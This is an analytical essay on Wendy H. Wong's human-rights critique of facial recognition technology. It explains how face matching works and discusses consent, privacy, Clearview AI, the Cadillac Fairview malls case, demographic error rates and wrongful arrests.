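# Wendy H. Wong on facial recognition technology and human rights

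## How faces become data, and the values Wong measures this against

Wendy H. Wong is a political scientist at the University of British Columbia's Okanagan campus who has spent nearly two decades studying nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) and how they bring human rights into world politics. In *We, the Data*, Wong (2023) extends that work to digital data and asks what happens to human rights when companies and governments record most of what people do. The book won the 2024 Balsillie Prize for Public Policy. Its fourth chapter, "Is Your Face Yours?", is about facial recognition technology, software that turns an image of a face into numbers and compares them with the numbers from other faces. Much of Wong's argument depends on that conversion.

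### From photograph to match

Light, angle, expression and camera noise make any two photographs of a person differ, so a program that looked for an exact copy would almost never find one. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a survey by the US National Academies, describes three-part software that matches faces despite these differences.

A detector finds the face in the picture, then often straightens, centres and shrinks it. The resulting image is commonly 112 by 112 pixels, too coarse to show pores or single hairs.

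Next, a feature extractor computes a template, the list of numbers that represents the face. Today's extractors are deep convolutional neural networks, programs that pass an image through many layers of arithmetic. The first layer weights and averages pixels to bring out coarse patterns. Each later layer works on the output of the one before, and the outputs look less and less like a face until the last layer produces the template. The National Academies warn that someone can, with some difficulty, turn a template back into a picture resembling the original face, and can also extract other information from it, such as the person's sex.

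Finally, a comparator takes two templates and works out how alike they are. One common method treats each template as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and measures the angle between the arrows. For templates *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they part. Vendors generally keep their formulas secret and report scores on scales of their own. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean a 90 per cent chance that both photographs show the same person.

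The system counts two faces as a match when their score reaches a threshold that someone has chosen. Raising the threshold makes it accept fewer strangers but reject more of the right people. Apila (2026), in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, studied this choice for European border checks, using a small recognition model and two collections of computer-generated faces. On the first collection, accepting one stranger in 1,000 required a threshold of 0.492, and accepting only one in 100,000 required 0.630. With the same model, the second collection gave thresholds of 0.640 and 0.725. Apila then tested the strictest threshold from each collection on real photographs taken in controlled conditions. The first rejected about 0.2 per cent of genuine pairs, and the second about 5.9 per cent. A "match" therefore depends partly on people's decisions about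 how much error to tolerate and which faces to use for calibration.

Operators use this technology in two different ways. A phone that unlocks by face compares the face at the camera with the template of its registered owner, which is called one-to-one matching, or verification. A casino that checks everyone at the door against a database of known cheats uses one-to-many matching, which the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) calls identification. The phone's owner set the system up and wants it to work, while the casino's guest may not know it is there.

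Searching is also the harder task. If one stranger in 100,000 is wrongly matched, comparing a single face against a million stored templates returns about ten strangers. Operators of big databases can compensate up to a point by raising the threshold. As the National Academies explain, the highest score among strangers grows only slowly with the size of the database, much as the tallest person in a crowd of 10,000 is only a little taller than the tallest in a crowd of 1,000. With well-lit pictures of cooperative people, the leading algorithms of 2023 returned the right entry in 99.9 per cent of searches of 12 million mugshots, but accuracy falls sharply with poor pictures. Criminal investigators usually do without a threshold. Their software returns a list of the most similar faces whether or not the person is in the database, and a human reviewer has to pick one or reject them all.

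All of this depends on an extractor that has learned which differences between pictures to ignore. Developers train it on photographs labeled by identity, adjusting the network until pictures of the same person yield similar templates and pictures of different people do not. They need photographs of many people, with many varied pictures of each. In 2014 researchers at Facebook greatly improved accuracy by training a network on 800 to 1,200 photographs of each of 4,030 people, or three to five million in all. The National Academies now recommend collections with millions of people and thousands of images per person.

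Labelled photographs in such numbers are expensive, so many researchers took them from the web. The makers of one widely used collection, CASIA-WebFace, gathered 494,414 images of 10,575 people from the film site IMDb without their consent, according to *Beyond Real Faces* (2025). Computer-generated faces only partly solve this problem, because the programs that generate them mostly learned from photographs of real people, including those in CASIA-WebFace.

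### Datafication and sticky data

Wong calls the wider process datafication, defined in the book's first chapter (which MIT Press released as a sample) as the recording, analysis and archiving of everyday activities as digital data. In a facial recognition system, a camera records a face, an extractor analyses it and a database archives the result. Wong distinguishes datafication from railways and electrification, which changed what economies could do, because datafication affects people directly by keeping a record of nearly everything they do. The contrast is a little too clean, since electric light also changed how people spent their evenings, but the point about the record still holds.

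Data of this kind are "sticky", like gum on a shoe. Wong gives four reasons in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's interview *We, the Data* (2023), which shares the book's title: the data are mundane, effectively permanent, linked and co-created. Wong is describing data about people in general, and the book's first chapter extends the idea to faces on doorbell video. The four features also apply fairly well to a single photograph of a face, though not all in the same way.

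Mundane data come from behaviour that people can hardly avoid, such as walking, taking a bus or using a search engine. Showing one's face in public is another example, and it is harder to avoid than using a search engine.

Wong describes data as lasting "effectively forever" because the people concerned do not know where their data went or what anyone did with them, even though a collector may delete them at some point. Developers have withdrawn several of the large web collections of face photographs, for example, but a person whose picture was in one has no practical way to find out who kept a copy. Aging also gives people little protection. The National Academies describe one person's photograph that many recent algorithms picked out from among 12 million others, using pictures taken 2 to 19 years later.

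Linkage means that collectors pool, sell and recombine the data they hold. A face database usually stores a template with a name, a location or a web address, so matching a single street snapshot can lead to whatever else is on file about that person. These links make the database of a company like Clearview AI, which has copied billions of face images from websites, much more than a collection of photos.

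Wong's examples of stickiness causing harm come from housing. Rafaela Aldaco, a single mother of two, lost a place in a housing programme because the screening company RentGrow reported a battery conviction from when she was eighteen, even though the courts had expunged it. She sued and lost. Samantha Johnson, looking for a flat in Oregon in 2018, found that automated background checks had merged her record with those of five other women, one of them in jail at the time. She persuaded a landlord to rent to her. Neither case involves a face, but a face search can do harm in the same two ways, by finding the right person's old record or by attaching someone else's. Wong also concludes from these cases that stickiness affects people unequally, and that race, class and occupation often make it worse.

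### Co-creation, and why "subject" is the wrong word

Co-creation is the most important idea in Wong's argument. Data about a person requires both someone who acts and someone who wants to record the act, so Wong concludes that neither has a full claim to the data. Wong also told UBC Okanagan News that the data people now want rights over did not exist in their current form until companies began collecting them in the 2000s.

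A photograph of a face fits this description, with some complications. The person in it may have done nothing except be visible. Often more than two parties are involved: a friend takes the picture, a website hosts it, and a developer who has met neither person computes a template. The template fits the description more clearly, because it did not exist until somebody chose to compute it, and nobody could have computed it without the face.

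Another reason Wong resists the phrase "my data" is that collectors rarely care about one person. Wong told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that they want data on millions of people so they can sort them into groups and make predictions about them. Training a face recognition system is similar, in that no single photograph made the CASIA-WebFace dataset useful.

Laws and technology companies commonly use the term "data subject" for a person whom data describe. Wong points out that, to a political scientist, a subject has little or no part in making the rules, and the word makes people sound passive in a process that depends on them. "Data citizen" is better because citizens help to make rules, but people are citizens of states, not corporations, and not everyone can afford to be a shareholder. Wong settles on "data stakeholder", meaning a person entitled to a say in how and why others collect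 and use data about people. This entitlement rests partly on co-creation, since data cannot exist without the people they describe, as Wong puts it in The Creative Process' *Does privacy exist anymore?*. It also rests on the human rights that everybody holds, whether or not they are a customer.

Wong acknowledges that the term "data stakeholdership" does not shift power by itself. One person's data are a negligible share of what a company collects, so someone who quits a service loses a good deal while the company loses almost nothing. People would have more power if they acted together, but somebody has to do the work of organising them. Wong's earlier research examined how activists put torture and land mines on the international agenda by repeating clear demands for years, and Wong hopes data stakeholdership can become a similar rallying point.

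Wong raises the hardest obstacle, which is that movements need people who know they have something in common, but algorithms put people in groups they did not choose and usually know nothing about. In the Schwartz Reisman interview, Wong asks how these people can act politically at all. Someone whose face is in a training set has thousands of fellow stakeholders but no way of meeting them. Wong's long-term remedy is a human right to data literacy, meaning an understanding of how and why others collect data about people.

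### The four values

Wong explains what is at stake by going back to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. René Cassin, a key member of the United Nations body that wrote it, pictured human rights as a portico, the columned porch of a temple, with four values at its foundation: liberty, dignity, equality and brotherhood. Wong reprints a drawing of the portico from Mary Ann Glendon's history of the Declaration, *A World Made New* (2001). She renames liberty "autonomy", to stress human agency, and brotherhood "community".

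Wong says outright that none of the four can be boiled down to a simple definition, and gives each only a short gloss:

- Autonomy means making choices freely and acting on them unencumbered.
- Dignity is the worth of a person, both in what the person feels and in how others treat them.
- Equality is the desire for treatment without discrimination and up to a certain baseline.
- Community has to do with social life and membership.

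Wong connects the four values through an idea from the political scientist Jack Donnelly, that human rights concern what people might become more than what they already are. The values are the conditions under which people can live up to their potential.

Wong assesses data collection against the values behind human rights instead of examining its effect on each existing right. International law contains dozens of rights, and Wong explains in the Schwartz Reisman interview that the effects on any particular one may change as AI advances, whereas the values should last. Wong also thinks that most discussion of AI and human rights goes no further than privacy and freedom of expression, and that policymakers tend to repair specific rights that have "gone wrong" online without asking what the rights were for.

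A deeper reason, Wong argues, is that people have until now understood these values mainly through physical integrity, in terms of bodies acting, thinking and learning, whereas datafication works less visibly. The argument has some force when applied to faces, because a camera can compute a template of someone's face without touching them or stopping them from walking on. That person might find that no familiar right had plainly been broken, and still ask whether they had any choice in the matter.

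These values are less precise than legal rules. A judge can decide whether a company broke a privacy statute, but would struggle to decide whether it had diminished community, especially without an agreed definition. The values can also conflict. Wong invents a couple, Jason and Claire Madeup, who disagree about their video doorbell. Jason wants to keep the street safe for its children, which is a kind of community, while Claire worries about the autonomy of pedestrians who cannot reach their bus without passing the cameras. The chapter does not rank the values in a way that would settle the disagreement. But Wong describes the book as agenda setting, and holds that people must first simplify the aims of future regulation. On that reading, legislators would use the four values to define the purpose of a rule about faces, and would still have to draft the rule.

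## Who owns the data made from a face: consent, privacy and Clearview AI

Wong raised the question of ownership in January 2021, the month that rioters stormed the US Capitol and investigators turned to facial recognition to identify them. Her essay appeared in *The Conversation*, and LLRX reprinted it as *As U.S. Capitol investigators use facial recognition, it begs the question*. The rest of the title asks who owns our faces. Wong admits that she felt a sense of justice when the technology was used against white supremacists, then asks what everyone else loses by its use. She wonders whether the data computed from a face are also part of the person, to keep or share as they like, or whether that is "a foolish expectation in our data-intensive world".

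The essay leaves open who owns the data made from a face. Much of it describes how widely facial recognition was already used. London, which had 627,727 CCTV cameras, was adding the technology, and Subaru was using it to spot distracted drivers. The essay's main commercial example is a group of Canadian shopping malls.

### Cadillac Fairview and the right to go unphotographed

In late July 2018, a shopper at the Chinook Centre in Calgary noticed that an electronic directory was displaying computer code that suggested facial recognition. A few days later, the Canadian privacy group PACC took the matter to the federal and Alberta privacy commissioners (PACC, 2020). The mall's owner, Cadillac Fairview, had built inconspicuous cameras into directories at 12 malls. A witness told Canadian legislators that the public might never have known without the glitch (openparliament.ca, 2022).

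The software photographed shoppers and estimated their age and gender. It deleted the photographs but kept the data it had computed from them. Wong writes of five million images, but British Columbia's privacy commissioner (OIPC BC) described them in a release as more than five million "biometric representations" of shoppers' faces, which are much closer to templates than to photographs. A contractor, Mappedin, stored them but could not tell investigators what they were for, CTV News reported. Cadillac Fairview said it had not known about them.

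The company argued that it wanted only shoppers' ages and genders, not their identities, and so held no personal information once the pictures were deleted. It also said it had informed shoppers through decals on the mall doors that referred to its privacy policy. OIPC Alberta's *Cadillac Fairview Collected 5 Million Shoppers' Images* (2020) reports that the commissioners concluded the company had acted without its customers' knowledge or consent. They recommended that it get express consent before using such technology again, but it refused to commit to doing so.

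Charlie Angus, a New Democrat member of parliament, responded that people have a right to go into public places without being photographed, tracked or put into "data surveillance machines". Wong replied in the 2021 essay that Angus was unfortunately wrong and "there is no such right". Wong added that because the company had kept no photographs, the problem was one of consent, not a violation of privacy rights.

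The second half of that reply is weak. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020) examined whether the company had collected personal information without valid consent under the country's private-sector privacy law. Consent is a large part of the right to privacy in that law, so a company that fails to get it has breached privacy. Wong's distinction is also uncomfortably close to the company's defence that deleting the pictures made the rest harmless. Wong's later work depends on the opposite view, that the numbers matter at least as much as the photograph.

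The first half is harder to judge, because Canada's Supreme Court had considered privacy in semi-public places two years earlier. Ryan Jarvis, a high school teacher, had used a concealed camera to film female students' faces and upper bodies during ordinary school activities. Prosecutors charged him with a form of voyeurism that requires secretly recording someone who reasonably expects privacy, for a sexual purpose. The trial judge acquitted him because of doubts about the sexual purpose. According to Mondaq, the Ontario appeal court found that purpose proved but still upheld the acquittal, because the students were in public parts of a school that already had security cameras.

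The Supreme Court of Canada convicted the teacher in *R. v. Jarvis* (2019). According to the court's summary, six judges joined the majority opinion, and Justice Malcolm Rowe, writing separately, agreed that the students had a reasonable expectation of privacy. In a piece also titled *R. v. Jarvis* (2019), the lawyer Stuart O'Connell describes the majority's test as whether a person would reasonably expect not to face the type of recording that took place. Knowing that others may see or film you is relevant but not decisive, so a student who walks past a security camera has not agreed to be filmed by a teacher's hidden camera.

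In the case of the malls, this reasoning supports Angus on some points and Wong on others. Nobody in a shopping centre can reasonably expect to go unseen, or even to stay out of other people's snapshots, so a general right against being photographed is indeed hard to find. But Angus had conflated being photographed with having one's face measured, and a shopper looking up a shoe shop could reasonably expect that the directory was not measuring their face.

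*Jarvis*, however, is a criminal case about a sexual offence and does not directly address facial recognition. Rowe objected even to the majority's use of constitutional privacy cases to interpret the voyeurism offence, and applying the majority's reasoning to commercial cameras would stretch it further. The philosopher Neil McArthur finds in *Is someone watching you?* that Canada offers little privacy protection against the technology, which supports Wong on the practical position. So Wong was roughly right about what a shopper could enforce in 2021, but too quick to conclude that no right was at stake.

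### Can anyone own a face template?

By 2023 Wong had an answer to the question in the essay's title, at least where data are concerned, which is that nobody owns them outright. Wong gives the subject a chapter of the book, "Data Rights", immediately before the one on faces. The argument rests on co-creation and can be set out in three steps:

1. Data about a person are co-created, so neither the person nor the collector has a full claim to them.
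2. Ownership can settle who may use a thing only if somebody has a full claim to it.
3. So ownership cannot settle who may use the data made from a face.

Wong states the first step and comes close to the second in telling the Schwartz Reisman Institute that with co-created data "there's no clear owner, even if there is a clear harm or effect". In the book's first chapter, Wong says the same difficulty hinders privacy and the "right to be forgotten", a right to have old data about oneself removed.

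A defender of property rights can answer step 2 fairly easily. Two people who write a song together can both own it, and the law has rules for what each may do without the other. If a face template has two makers, it might follow that both must agree before anyone uses it, which would give the person in the picture a veto.

Step 1 faces a more awkward objection. Someone who secretly copies a diary has helped to make the copy, but hardly anyone would say this entitles them to help decide who reads it. Jarvis's recordings were co-created in Wong's sense, since they needed both him and the students, yet his part in making them gave him no claim that the court had to respect. Perhaps a contribution counts only when the maker had permission to make it. If so, a claim over the data depends on consent, and co-creation alone does little to establish one.

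Wong could accept all this and point out that it helps the property owner less than it seems to, because the students had a complaint against Jarvis regardless of who owned the footage. Their case is close to what Wong means by a clear harm without a clear owner, and it suggests that ownership was the wrong question to ask.

Wong also has a reason to oppose data ownership, which would let people sell their data. In a summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, Wong complains that people learn to think of data as a commodity to be bought and sold like oil, and asks readers to imagine data as part of themselves instead. If everybody owned their own face template, companies would presumably buy it through their terms of service, and most people would click "agree".

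Collective ownership might avoid this. In February 2022 Wong co-hosted a discussion at which Divya Siddarth, a political economist then at Microsoft, proposed data cooperatives, which would deal with companies on their members' behalf and owe those members a duty of loyalty. Petra Molnar, who studies surveillance at borders, doubted whether ownership means much to people who have no power to assert it, such as refugees. Both views are in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Kitchen Table explores data rights in a world of power imbalances*. A cooperative fits Wong's idea of data stakeholders fairly well, because it gives people a say without assuming that each controls a separate piece of property. But it would do little for people whose faces a company has collected without their knowledge, because they have no reason to join.

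Co-creation also gives people more standing than Wong had allowed them a year before the book came out. *Our lives have become Data* (2022), a report in the student newspaper The Aquinian on a lecture in New Brunswick, quotes Wong as saying that a person is the source of data but is "not creating it". Wong asked that audience whether data from your face belong to you or to whoever collects them. In the book, Wong answers that they belong fully to neither, but at least counts the person as a co-creator of the data rather than only their source.

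### From privacy to autonomy and dignity

Privacy was much more prominent in Wong's argument in 2021 than it later was. The essay lists the right to privacy first among the things people lose when their faces become data, and mentions "our rights to privacy as individuals" again near the end. The emphasis then shifted over about two years. A Down to Business podcast from Wong's time at the University of Toronto was already titled *How facial recognition technology impacts our dignity, autonomy and human rights*. In the October 2022 lecture, Wong described privacy and freedom from surveillance as only a handful of the rights that matter. A year later, Wong told the Schwartz Reisman Institute, "It's not about privacy, it's about autonomy and dignity."

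One of Wong's reasons is that faces are public. People show them to everyone they meet, and Wong finds it "kind of strange" to call a face private.

Wong also makes an argument about persuasion. She says that talk of privacy gets a "So what?" from people who believe they have nothing to hide. This may well be true, and it is a reason to choose different words in a campaign, but it does not show that the harm is something other than a loss of privacy. At the 2022 discussion, Dafna Dror-Shpoliansky, a legal researcher, explained the indifference differently. If a stranger in a shopping mall asked your age and which shops you planned to visit, you would find it easy to refuse, but with hidden collection "you don't sense it". The Cadillac Fairview cameras were estimating people's ages in this hidden way.

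The most important reason is that the wrong can occur when data are collected. Wong told The Creative Process that some data should not be collected at all because collecting them is excessive and violates autonomy and dignity, and "you can't just go back and fix that by making it private". A company that encrypted its face templates, admitted no outsiders and never suffered a leak would have protected privacy, if privacy means secrecy. Wong's objection is that it should not have had the templates at all, because it was treating people as a means to profit.

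Many defenders of privacy would agree, and would say that the version of privacy Wong rejects is a narrow one. In an essay for the Frankfurt gallery Schirn, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger argue that people are relaxed about showing their names and faces because these habits date from a time when most strangers were hard to identify. On their account, a face in a crowd was obscure, though never secret, and facial recognition removes that obscurity. *Jarvis* relies on a similarly broad idea of privacy, and so do laws that restrict collection as well as disclosure.

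Wong is not alone in finding privacy a hard concept to use, though. *Privacy's Loose Grip on Facial Recognition* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, argues that privacy concepts become harder to apply consistently as people learn more about how the systems are made and where the images travel. Wong and privacy lawyers may disagree partly over words, since a lawyer who talks about control and context is defending much of what Wong calls autonomy. The disagreement matters more when someone has to explain why a particular company is in the wrong, and the company says it took only what everyone could already see.

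### Clearview AI

Clearview AI has made that defence more insistently than anyone else. It was a small, secretive start-up when it launched its app in 2017. Kashmir Hill, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, discovered the company in 2019 through a legal memo describing an app that could identify anyone from a picture, she said in a talk covered by the Harvard Gazette (2023). According to the New Statesman, the company eventually took advice from a crisis communications expert, and its co-founder, Hoan Ton-That, agreed to an interview. Hill's article appeared in January 2020 under the headline "The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It" (Privacy International, *The end of privacy?*, 2021).

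Clearview had scraped the web, automatically copying faces from social media and other sites. It had about three billion when Hill's article appeared and later some 30 billion, Hill told the podcast of EFF, an American digital rights group. The company computes a template from each face and stores it with the address of the page where the picture appeared. As Hill explained to Apple News, a user submits a photograph of a stranger and the software searches for the most similar templates. It returns other pictures that may show the same person, with links that often lead to a name.

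The size of the database makes the app useful but also makes mistakes more likely. Even at a hypothetical error rate of one false match per 100 million images, a search of 30 billion images would return about 300 lookalikes for someone to sort through.

Engineers at bigger companies could have built the same tool. Google and Facebook decided that a tool for identifying strangers was too radical to release, according to the Social Science Research Council's description of Hill's book *Your Face Belongs to Us*. Clearview let private investors use its app, pitched it to businesses and offered it to thousands of police agencies. Ton-That told the BBC in March 2023 that American police forces had run nearly a million searches, Reason (2024) reports, and agencies had used the app to identify suspects in the Capitol riot. Police in New Orleans also relied on its faulty matches to arrest an innocent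 Black man. Investors valued the company at $130 million in July 2021, when it raised $30 million, as Tim Hornyak notes in the *Literary Review*. These figures are several years old and are a poor guide to the company's size or customers in 2026.

According to Reason, Clearview argues that it does for photographs what Google does for links and text. The company says the pictures were on public websites where anybody could see them, and that collecting them is no less acceptable than what search engines do when they routinely copy and index public pages without asking each person mentioned.

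The analogy is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. Google does hold enormous amounts of information about people who never agreed to it, and a search on a name can be as damaging as a search on a face. But a name search requires a name, which a woman on a train can decide not to give to the man opposite. Clearview's kind of search takes away that protection, because he can start from her face. Each photograph may have been public, but nobody could connect them to an unknown passenger until Clearview computed the link. This is Hartzog and Selinger's point about obscurity, and it is also where datafication, in Wong's sense, adds information that the photographs did not contain.

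The claim that people made their own photographs public is weaker still. Wong's essay does not mention Clearview, and in places it concedes too much to this defence by saying that "we have volunteered our faces" on social media. But Wong also observes that Facebook's tagging tool picked out the other people in a user's photographs. Those people had not volunteered their faces. Hill argued at the 2022 discussion that individuals cannot protect themselves by staying offline, because anyone connected to them may upload the data.

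Wong's comments on the company in interviews are brief. In 2023, Wong said that Hill's work on Clearview and other face datasets had been "really useful" at a time when critical journalism was harder to find. Wong's argument runs into a difficulty when it is applied to Clearview. If data belong partly to whoever recorded them, Clearview can say that it has a partial claim to the templates because they would not exist without its engineers. Co-creation also takes away the person's strongest-sounding objection, that the data are theirs.

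To resist this, Wong has to rely on the other basis for data stakeholdership, the human rights that people hold whether or not they helped to make anything. The objection to Clearview is then that it gives strangers and police forces power over people who had no say in it. That argument seems better, but it hardly depends on co-creation.

Property and privacy claims have had some effect against Clearview. Social media companies took action against it for scraping their sites, though to protect their own platforms rather than the people in the pictures. Privacy law has been more effective, and regulators in several countries have used it to declare the company's methods illegal.

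### MegaFace and the photographer's permission

The makers of MegaFace, the other collection Wong mentions, had a better claim to permission. Computer scientists at the University of Washington built it from photographs that users of Flickr, a photo-sharing site, had released under Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a picture on stated conditions. However, the photographer grants the licence as the copyright holder, and is often not the person in the picture. A parent could license photographs of a birthday party without asking any of the guests.

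With MegaFace, ownership worked more or less as the law intends, yet nobody asked the people whose faces the researchers used. This supports Wong's doubts about property more clearly than Clearview does, because Clearview's supporters and critics can still dispute whether it had any right to copy the pictures.

Clearview also keeps faces for a different purpose, which is to let users find out who someone is. Researchers used MegaFace to train and test algorithms, and nobody could use it to identify a stranger with a phone, so the harm to any one person in it is harder to name. It contributed to better software for others to use, and research collections like it have been widely used. For *Who's using your face?*, the Financial Times worked with Adam Harvey, a researcher in Berlin who had gathered more than 300 face datasets and found some 5,000 academic papers citing them. Companies including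 Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and SenseTime had published some of those papers, and the uses ranged from passport control to crowd surveillance.

Wong compares this work with social science research. Wong told The Creative Process that university researchers have to go through an "onerous" ethics process before interviewing activists. They must explain how people will consent, how the researchers will protect the data, and how someone who changes their mind halfway through can withdraw. Wong thinks the makers of AI put less emphasis on the humanity in their data. Wong expressed the same concern in the title of a June 2025 reply in *Critical AI* to the AI researcher Samuel Bowman about large language models, "Don't Forget That There Are People in the Data".

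The interview rules would be hard to apply to millions of photographs. An interviewer knows who is being interviewed, but people who collect photographs from the web would have to identify the people in them, most obviously with facial recognition, before asking them for anything.

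## What facial recognition does to autonomy, dignity, equality and community

If ownership and privacy miss part of the harm that facial recognition does, Wong's four values have to account for it. Wong outlines the case in the book's first chapter. Turning faces into data challenges ideas about dignity, and organisations have deployed the technology in ways that proved biased against certain races and genders. Its spread among companies and officials threatens autonomy, and possibly community when they use it against particular groups. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and some are much better supported than others.

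### Autonomy

The examples in Wong's 2021 essay, as reprinted by LLRX, are mostly about movement. Belgrade was about to get a network of high-definition cameras. Danilo Krivokapić, director of the Serbian campaign group SHARE Foundation, warned that the system would compare people in the street with photographs on file, making it possible to follow someone across the city in real time. In London, protesters gathered in February 2020 around a mobile police unit outside a shopping centre. Wong concluded that the technology gives governments more ways to "track and constrain the movement of people".

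London's Metropolitan Police have since gone much further, scanning 4.2 million faces in public places in 2025, according to HR Law Canada. US immigration officers now have a phone app called Mobile Fortify that checks faces.

Wong defines autonomy mainly as freedom from constraint, but tracking people is different from constraining them. A camera that recognises a commuter does not stop her catching her train. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that people are less free when officials can track them, even if nobody interferes with them.

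In an interview with The Creative Process, while discussing data about the dead, Wong treats people's discretion over what they tell others as part of autonomy. People talk to the police differently from how they talk to friends, for example. Someone who goes to a clinic or a union meeting uses the same discretion in deciding whom to tell. If the police can look up where her face appeared that day, she can no longer decide whether they find out.

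There is less evidence that people change their behaviour. Wong's essay has no data on whether people in Belgrade or London avoid places because of the cameras, and 4.2 million scans might equally suggest that Londoners carried on as before. But where a government punishes people for what it sees them do, tracking quickly constrains them. Iranian authorities use facial recognition to monitor women who protest by refusing to wear the hijab, according to Reason's *Is Facial Recognition a Useful Public Safety Tool or Something Sinister?* A woman deciding whether to go out bareheaded has to consider the cameras, even if they never identify her.

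The comparison with Iran is imperfect because democratic police forces answer to courts. But police in Edmonton are testing body cameras that scan for people the force considers "high-risk offenders", and an officer wearing one can act on a match immediately. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), the researcher Kate Robertson says the trial is probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she has seen in Canada.

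The hardest case for Wong is the identification of the Capitol rioters, where she wanted the technology to work. The rioters themselves have little to complain of, since they attacked a legislature in front of cameras and autonomy hardly includes a right to do that unidentified. Investigators also started with a crime and looked for the people who committed it, whereas the Belgrade cameras would watch everyone in case somebody turned out to be of interest. Wong's essay does not separate these two uses, but a person could consistently accept the first and oppose the second.

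The harm that Wong asks about falls on everyone else in the database. Kashmir Hill asked a Harvard audience whether police should look for a shoplifter among 30 billion faces, "including probably all of us in this room", the Harvard Gazette reports. Hill added that people could use the technology to intimidate journalists or political opponents. Anyone who can use the software to identify a rioter can also identify somebody who stood outside holding a placard, unless they choose not to or the law forbids it.

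Hu (2025), in *Facial Recognition AI*, studies a similar case, the New York police's search for the man who shot the insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024. The city put its surveillance system in place after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and by 2024 police were using it in an ordinary murder inquiry. Few people would object to finding a killer, but the city will still have the system when the suspects are less alarming. A sense of justice about the worst offenders is therefore a poor guide to whether a city should build one.

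### Dignity

Wong's argument about dignity starts with the face. In the 2021 essay, Wong points out that faces are among the first things babies learn to recognise, and calls the face "a fundamental part of who we are as a species". Wong later told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that people ought to be treated "not as means for profit". The argument requires both that faces matter in a special way and that turning them into data uses people merely as a means.

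The philosopher Emmanuel Levinas gave a well-known version of the first idea. He put the face-to-face encounter, in which one person has to respond to another, at the root of ethics. A camera can measure a face without any such encounter. But a template looks nothing like a face, and fingerprints also identify people, though nobody ties human dignity to them. The practical difference is that people show their faces to everyone and, as EFF notes, cannot easily change them as they could a credit card number.

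The second idea recalls Immanuel Kant's rule against treating people merely as a means, and the word "merely" is important. A border guard uses a traveller's face as a means of checking a passport, but the traveller knows this and wants the check to succeed. A phone that unlocks by face also computes a template. If converting a face into a template were enough to violate dignity, millions of people would violate their own dignity by unlocking their phones. The claim in Wong's preview is too broad unless it is about people who had no say.

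For Wong, dignity covers how others treat a person as well as how she feels. A directory that measures a shopper's face can therefore violate her dignity even if she never learns of it, feels no humiliation and goes about her day as usual. The students whom Ryan Jarvis filmed were wronged before any of them found out. Secrecy may even make the treatment worse, because people cannot refuse something they do not know about.

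This seems a good reply, but it does not make every secret template a grave wrong. Estimating a shopper's age to count visitors is a fairly small insult. The charge is more serious when the result decides how other people treat her. Wong's essay mentions HireVue, whose software assessed job applicants from their images. An applicant whom a program rejects on that basis has a much stronger complaint than the shopper does. HireVue's software analyzed faces rather than identifying people, but identification can have similar effects when a face leads to an old criminal record. Wong connects dignity with the permanence and linkage of data because nobody can know, when data are collected, what others will later do with them.

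### Equality

Wong's claim about equality is the easiest to test with numbers. The Aquinian reported that Wong said in the 2022 lecture that facial recognition works less well on dark-skinned and non-male faces, and that this has real consequences for Black people.

The best-known study behind claims of this kind is *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by skin type, and ran them through commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++. The programs misidentified the gender of up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

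However, the programs tested in *Gender Shades* classified people's gender and did not identify anyone. Software can get a woman's gender wrong and still match two pictures of her correctly, so the study does not show how often a search picks the wrong person. The products it tested are also now more than eight years old.

Better evidence on identification comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit. In 2019, NIST found that most of them performed differently across demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* distinguishes two kinds of error. Misses, in which the software fails to link two photographs of the same person, depend heavily on picture quality, and bad lighting can cause more of them for dark-skinned people. False matches, in which it links photographs of different people, vary by group even when the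 pictures are excellent, possibly because developers trained the software on too few faces from some groups. Better cameras would therefore reduce the misses but leave most of the false matches, the errors that lead police to the wrong person.

False match rates still differ widely between groups. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, reports how often one recent algorithm wrongly matched pairs of different men aged 20 to 35 at a single threshold. It wrongly matched about one pair in 24,000 when both men were born in Poland, one in 1,600 when both were born in Vietnam and one in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana.

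NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test of searches against a database of 349,746 people photographed at border crossings. In the example it highlights, searches for East Asian women produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for European women, and searches for West African women about 19 times as often. Elsewhere in the same table, the multiple was no more than three. NIST warns that these figures do not carry over to other databases, partly because a group with more people in the database has more chances of a false match.

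The database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If almost all false matches were between women from the same region, a rough correction for group size would cut the East Asian figure from 200 to about 60 but raise the West African figure from 19 to about 50. The results also show that "dark-skinned and non-male" does not fully describe who is at risk.

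To see why such differences matter, suppose a system compares one face with *N* others and wrongly matches each with probability *f*. The expected number of false matches is *N* × *f*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

| False match rate | Expected false matches among 10 million faces | Chance of any false match among 100,000 faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | about 10% |
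| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | about 63% |

If the rate is ten times higher, the person being searched for resembles 100 strangers instead of 10. In this model, the system makes a separate comparison with every entry, and every entry is equally likely to match. As NIST points out, some search algorithms work differently, so only a direct test can measure their errors.

A false match does the most damage when a police officer believes it. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours after software linked a shop's surveillance video to his driving licence photograph. Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*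 reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026.

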